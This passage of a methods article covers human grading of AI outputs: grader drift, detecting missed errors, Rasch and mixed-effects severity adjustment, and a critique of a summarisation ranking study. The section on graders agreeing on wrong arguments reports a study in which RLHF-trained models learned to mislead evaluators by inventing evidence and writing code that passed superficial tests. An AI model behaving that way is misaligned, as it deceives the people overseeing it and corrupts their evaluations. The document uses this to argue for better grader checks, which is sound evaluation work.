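| Four graders, 36 anchor scores a week | Inside | Inside | At the limit | Outside | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The table leaves out random variation in the weekly averages. Nine anchors a week would probably not reveal this drift in one grader, though they might reveal someone who suddenly became a point stricter. The pooled chart is better at detecting drift that graders share, but it can hide opposite changes by individuals, so a study should look at both pooled and individual results. Uto (2022) points out in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* that severity often changes gradually. Several weeks of small movements in one direction therefore deserve attention, even if none is outside the expected range.

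A chart of grading time takes little effort to add. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) plotted how long each of seven people took to grade 60 pairs of stories. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept the data from one very fast reader, partly because that person's pace stayed steady. They also recalculated the main result without each person in turn. A sudden increase in speed is a reason to check a grader's work, but a grader's standard can change even when their pace doesn't.

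When a check reveals drift, the team should find out why before retraining anyone. If a grader has begun to deduct points for something the rubric permits, an example may be enough to correct this. If the rubric is ambiguous and the team changes it, graders need to rescore earlier work that the change affects. In the undergraduate study, graders said they felt stricter with a written rubric than without one, so introducing a new version halfway through can itself cause a shift.

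### When graders agree on a wrong argument

Graders can pass all these checks even when they have accepted the same false argument. Two graders who miss the error agree with each other, and each gives a duplicate the same score as the original. If the experts who scored the anchor also missed the error, the chart shows no deviation.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, showed that training can make wrong answers more convincing. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people are expected to approve of. They trained small models on reading questions and programming tasks, then paid people to judge the answers within three to ten minutes. After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved more of their answers and accepted wrong ones more often. The models had learned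 to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried.

Those models are now old, and experts with more time might have done better. But the study shows why graders' approval can't be the only check on a model trained to win approval. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people who evaluated models' answers relied heavily on features as obvious as length, formality and the number of citations.

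More recent evidence suggests that experts still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. If two people each caught 44% of errors independently, both would still miss 31%. These rates may not apply to checking proofs, which is a different task, but they show why a study should measure how many errors its graders catch instead of assuming they catch them.

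A study can do this with solutions that are known to be flawed. Researchers can plant an error in a correct proof, or use a model's solution that makes a claim with a known counterexample. It is best to use both kinds, because planted errors are easy to make in large numbers but, as Pandit and colleagues warn, may not resemble the errors models make naturally. The most useful natural examples are persuasive solutions that earlier graders passed before someone found the flaw. The set should also include sound solutions, because without them a grader who rejected everything would score perfectly.

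Graders should name the flaw as well as give a score, because an average score can hide two opposite changes. Suppose half of the anchors have a serious flaw, and missing it raises a grader's score by four points. If tired graders miss these flaws 15 percentage points more often, the average anchor score rises by 0.5 × 0.15 × 4 = 0.3 points. If they also become 0.3 points stricter on average, a chart of the average score will stay flat even though they are missing more flaws. A separate chart of the share of known flaws that graders identify would show the decline.

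Machine-written critiques may help graders find errors, but they can also lead graders to repeat the machine's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people's accuracy with and without AI assistance on 122 difficult questions. One form of assistance raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions the AI model had answered correctly, but by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. Such help can raise overall accuracy while doing little to help people catch the errors that matter most.

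Graders who rely on the same critique are not giving independent opinions, so their agreement can also look better than it is. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four people who rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A single paper is weak evidence, and the shared critique may have corrected some misjudgements.

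The issue summaries shown to judges in the Open Proof Corpus carry a similar risk. It is safer for graders to record a verdict and the first false step before they see any critique. They can then revise both, and researchers keep the original and revised versions. On solutions with known flaws, researchers can count how many errors the critique helped graders find and how many correct objections it led them to drop.

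## Adjusting scores for strict and lenient graders

Training narrows differences in severity but rarely removes them, so a solution's score depends partly on who graded it. *Measuring the Impact of Judge Severity* argues that training does not easily change how judges see a performance, and that correcting the scores afterwards is more manageable and fairer. To correct them, researchers have to determine whether low scores come from a strict grader or a weak batch of solutions, which is difficult.

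### The many-facet Rasch model

The standard method comes from Linacre (1989), in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*. It places quality, criterion difficulty and severity on one scale and uses them to predict each score:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − criterion difficulty − severity − threshold_k

P_k is the probability that a grader gives a solution level k on a criterion, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the level below. The threshold is the difficulty of reaching level k from the level below. The scale is in logits, or log-odds units.

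Suppose a solution has a quality of 1, and the criterion difficulty and threshold are both 0. For a grader with a severity of 0.8, the log-odds are 0.2, so if the score is one of the two levels, this grader gives the higher one with probability 0.55. For a grader with a severity of −0.8, the log-odds are 1.8 and the probability is 0.86.

The next table extends the example to a scale from 0 to 3, with thresholds of −1.5, 0 and 1.5.

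| Expected score | Strict grader (0.8) | Average grader (0) | Lenient grader (−0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middling solution (quality 1) | 1.62 | 2.09 | 2.46 |
| Near-perfect solution (quality 4) | 2.83 | 2.92 | 2.96 |

The strict grader takes almost half a point off the middling solution but less than a tenth of a point off the near-perfect one. Scores near the top of a scale have little room to differ, so adding the same number of points to all of a grader's scores will overcorrect the high ones.

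Software estimates all the terms together by finding the values that best fit the recorded scores. Researchers can then calculate a fair average, the score they would expect a solution to get from a grader of average severity. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes, works through an example in which 18 raters scored essays from a German language examination. Adjustment raised the average of one candidate, who happened to get the two strictest raters, from 4.33 to 4.84, enough to move up a level. It would have changed the level of about one candidate in six.

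Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, give a more extreme case from an examination for laboratory technicians. Two candidates who scored 25 and 33 points out of 45 were almost equal after adjustment, because the first had stricter judges. The adjustment made a large difference to a few people but barely changed the overall order, as the raw and adjusted rankings of all 287 candidates correlated at 0.976.

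"Average severity" means the average across the graders in the study, so if they are all too strict, the fair averages will be too low. Anchor solutions can correct for this.

### Checking whether a grader fits the model

The adjustment assumes that a strict grader is strict in a consistent way. Fit statistics test this by comparing each actual score with the score and variance that the Rasch model predicts:

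Outfit = average of [(actual − expected)² / variance]

Infit = sum of (actual − expected)² / sum of variances

Both should be close to 1. A higher value means the grader is more erratic than predicted. A lower value means the scores are too predictable, as when a grader gives nearly everything a middle score or lets one overall impression decide the score on every criterion. Researchers commonly accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, though some use 0.7 to 1.3. The strictest rater in the Council of Europe example had an infit of 0.93. The adjustment works best for raters like this one, who are harsh but consistent.

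Outfit reacts more strongly than infit to isolated unexpected scores. Suppose a lenient grader scores 19 middling solutions about as predictably as expected, each with a variance of about 0.6, then gives a 1 to the near-perfect solution in the table. That score raises outfit to about 6.4 but infit only to about 1.3. The grader may have misread the solution, or may be the only person who found its error. Someone should reread the solution before discarding the grader's work.

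Researchers can also average the unexplained differences for each solution to see which solutions graders find hard to score. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, did this for 1,600 summaries graded by eight people and 17 language models. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but the sizes of their unexplained differences for each summary on each criterion correlated at only 0.15. The summaries that were hard for people to score were therefore mostly not the ones that were hard for the language models.

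The thresholds are a check on the rubric itself, because they should rise from one level to the next. If they do not, at least one level is never the most likely score, whatever the quality of the reasoning, and the rubric's author may need to merge it with an adjacent level. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found disordered thresholds when nine language models rated hateful comments, even on a question about violence where agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758).

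### Why graders must overlap

If two groups of graders have no solutions in common, a researcher cannot tell from the scores whether the first group was stricter or had worse solutions. Adding 1 to the severity of every grader in that group and 1 to the quality of every solution they scored would leave all the predicted scores unchanged.

The overlap can be indirect. If grader A shares solutions with B, and B shares other solutions with C, A's severity can still be compared with C's. In the Council of Europe example, one rater scored two essays from each of the other 17 raters' batches. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three unconnected groups.

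In the technicians' examination, Linacre and colleagues had three judges each score a different third of a candidate's work, so no work was graded twice. They varied which three judges each candidate got. This design lets us compare how strict the judges are only if a candidate has the same level of ability across the whole examination. That assumption is riskier for AI models, which may do much better on some problems than on others.

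The earlier design, in which ten graders each score every model on a different set of five problems, also has no overlap. We therefore can't separate a grader's severity from the difficulty of that grader's problems. This affects the models' absolute scores but not their ranking. Having all ten graders score a few of the same anchor solutions would provide the overlap needed to separate severity from difficulty.

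### Simpler corrections

The simplest correction is to subtract each grader's average from that grader's scores. This works well when all graders score the same solutions, and reasonably well when each gets a large random share. It fails when graders see work of different quality, for example when one grader is a point too strict and happens to get the better solutions.

| | First grader's batch | Second grader's batch | Gap |
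|---|---|---|---|
| True average | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Raw average | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| After subtracting each grader's average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a correction based on shared solutions | 6 | 4 | 2 |

When graders score work of different quality, subtracting each grader's average removes the real difference in quality along with the difference in severity, and leaves a worse result than the raw scores. This can easily happen if each grader works on a different AI model's output. In real data from the Council of Europe example, two raters had raw averages of 3.45 and 3.48, so subtraction would have treated them as equally strict. After adjusting for the quality of the essays they graded, their averages were 3.15 and 3.94.

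Standardising also divides by the standard deviation of the grader's scores. This helps if one grader uses the whole scale and another only the middle, but it assumes that their batches are equally varied. If one batch has a standard deviation of 2 points and the other 0.5, a solution one point above average gets 0.5 in the first and 2.0 in the second, even if both graders apply the same standard.

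Severity may also change with the quality of the work. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this on machine graders of essays. The author grouped the essays by one human rater's scores and compared the machines' scores with a second human's, so that random errors by the first could not create a false pattern. On two of four essay sets, the machines were relatively harsher on better essays. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where severity varies like this, adjusting each grader's scores by a single number cannot correct it.

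Mixed-effects regression is usually a better choice than subtraction or standardising:

score = overall average + solution effect + grader effect + criterion effect + error

It estimates the solution and grader effects together, so with enough overlap it can separate a grader's strictness from the weakness of a batch. It also makes smaller adjustments when there is less evidence. With the earlier illustrative variances of 0.10 for severity and 0.40 for the remainder, the difference between two graders' severities has a variance of 0.20. If the graders share m solutions, the average gap between their scores on those solutions estimates this difference with an error variance of 0.80/m. The table shows how much severity error remains when a researcher compares the graders' other solutions.

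| Shared solutions | No adjustment | Adjustment by the full gap | Adjustment by the regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

With two shared solutions, adjusting by the full gap doubles the error. The regression adjusts by only a third of the gap, so it still reduces the error somewhat. These figures assume that the researcher knows the variances, which a small study will estimate poorly.

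*Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings* shows that the many-facet Rasch model is a special case of this family of regressions. An ordinary mixed-effects regression treats every step on the scale as equal, while the Rasch model estimates a threshold for each step. Ordinary regression is probably adequate if graders use most of a 0–7 scale. Estimating thresholds matters more on short scales or when most scores are at the top.

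A mixed-effects regression can produce adjusted scores even when graders share no solutions. It effectively treats their batches as equally good on average, so a researcher has to check separately whether the graders scored any of the same solutions. Pairwise preferences avoid the problem because a grader's general severity cancels out when comparing two solutions.

### A new ranking of 19 summarisation systems

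*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the Rasch model to people's ratings of AI summaries of news articles, not reasoning. Fifteen graders rated the summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 systems, counting human-written summaries and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

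At least two people rated 371 of the summaries. Weighted kappa on these ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Most graders gave a large share of 7s, which tends to lower kappa. Some graders were consistently strict or lenient, and one strict grader also mostly used the middle of the scale.

A system called T5 had the highest raw average among the AI models. After adjustment, two smaller systems trained on human feedback scored above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems because some had more lenient graders than others.

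This conclusion depends on a step that the paper does not describe. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each system, and each fit has its own zero point, so they needed to put all 19 sets of estimates on one scale before ranking the systems.

Suppose two systems both have a true quality of 1, and each fit sets the average severity of its graders to 0. Two graders with severities of −0.5 and 0.5 rate the first system, and its estimated quality is 1. The same two people rate the second system, along with a third whose severity is 1.5. Their average severity is 0.5, so the fit lowers all three severities and the system's estimated quality by 0.5. The second system appears half a logit worse only because a third, stricter person also graded it.

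Grader severity alone is unlikely to explain a large change in the ranking. Most graders rated all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a strict grader should have lowered every system's average by a similar amount. One of the two human-feedback systems had also already moved from third to second among the AI models in a version of the analysis with no grader terms. That version also used separate fits. The Rasch scale stretches differences near the top, which could also have contributed to the change because so many scores were 7s.

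The researchers tried to include the system as an extra term in a single model but could not estimate it, probably because every summary belongs to one system. Raising a system's term by 1 and lowering the terms for all its summaries by 1 would leave the predicted scores unchanged. A joint analysis does not need the system term. Researchers could fit all the summaries together with one severity per grader, then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. If the two human-feedback systems still came first, the case for the new ranking would be much stronger. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the study as a proof of concept.

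Cong and colleagues also fitted one model for people and another for machines, but their main comparisons were correlations. A correlation does not depend on where each scale has its zero, so this problem does not affect those comparisons.

### Severity on separate criteria

With an analytic rubric, researchers can estimate how strict each grader is on each criterion by adding a term to the Rasch model for every combination of grader and criterion. In the Council of Europe example, graders' severity on a criterion differed from their general severity by at least twice the standard error in 10 of the 54 combinations. Chance would produce two or three. Sachdeva and Boudol found significant differences in 30 of 90 combinations of language model and question.

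Suppose a grader is one logit too strict on logical validity, one logit too lenient on clarity, and average on everything else. The grader's overall severity is 0, so a general adjustment changes nothing, and the validity scores stay too low. This matters most when validity alone decides whether a solution passes. Estimating severity separately for each criterion can reveal the problem, which holistic scores cannot do, but it takes more data because each estimate comes from the scores on only one criterion.

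The Rasch model also treats a grader's scores on different criteria as independent evidence about a solution. According to Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, the elements that produce a score operate independently. A halo effect breaks this assumption. In the earlier example of four criteria whose errors correlate at 0.6, an analysis that assumes independence would underestimate the standard error by 40%, giving a margin of error of 0.30 points instead of 0.50.

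The summarisation study is vulnerable to this problem because its instructions let graders include the other three criteria in "overall quality", so some of the evidence counted twice. The four ratings were highly consistent (average Cronbach's alpha of 0.85), which the researchers took as support for treating them as measures of one quality, but a halo effect would produce the same result. Many summaries had only one grader, so the researchers cannot tell from their analysis whether those summaries were good or the grader just had a good impression of them.

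The halo effect also makes a sample look larger than it is. The Council of Europe chapter cites a rule of thumb of at least 30 scores per grader and at least 10 per level of the scale. A grader who scores eight solutions on four criteria has 32 scores and nominally meets the first requirement. If their errors correlate at 0.6, those scores carry about as much information as 11 independent ones.

### When the strict grader is right

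A grader may give lower scores because they find more errors. The Council of Europe chapter suggests that the most senior rater may be the strictest because they notice small flaws that others overlook. Adjusting for severity would then discount the flaws that only the best reader noticed.

Suppose two people grade the same ten proofs. Six are sound and deserve a 7, and four are flawed and deserve a 3. One grader is careful, scores all ten correctly, and averages 5.4. The other misses the flaws in two proofs, gives them a 7, and averages 6.2. Adjusting both graders to their joint average of 5.8 adds 0.4 to each of the careful grader's scores and subtracts 0.4 from each of the other's.

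| | Correct score | Careful grader, adjusted | Other grader, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six sound proofs | 7 | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Two flawed proofs, both graders notice | 3 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Two flawed proofs, only the careful grader notices | 3 | 3.4 | 6.6 |

The adjustment has made all of the careful grader's correct scores wrong. The other grader's scores are still the same for the two proofs with missed flaws as for the sound ones. A Rasch analysis would have the same problem because it also uses only the scores. If both graders had missed a flaw, no adjustment could recover it.

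The pattern of differences can help show whether one grader is stricter or the other missed an error. These graders agree exactly on eight proofs and differ by four points on the other two, which suggests a missed error. A stricter grader would more often score a point or so lower on many of the imperfect proofs. Researchers should therefore compare the scores proof by proof before adjusting anything, and check the largest differences against the false steps that each grader named. They should correct missed errors in the scores themselves and adjust only for the severity that remains. Since severity can change during a study, they may also need to estimate it separately for each period.

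Researchers who adjust scores should publish the raw ranking beside the adjusted one, along with the number of solutions that more than one grader scored. If the two rankings differ, they can repeat the analysis leaving out one grader at a time to see whether one person caused the difference.
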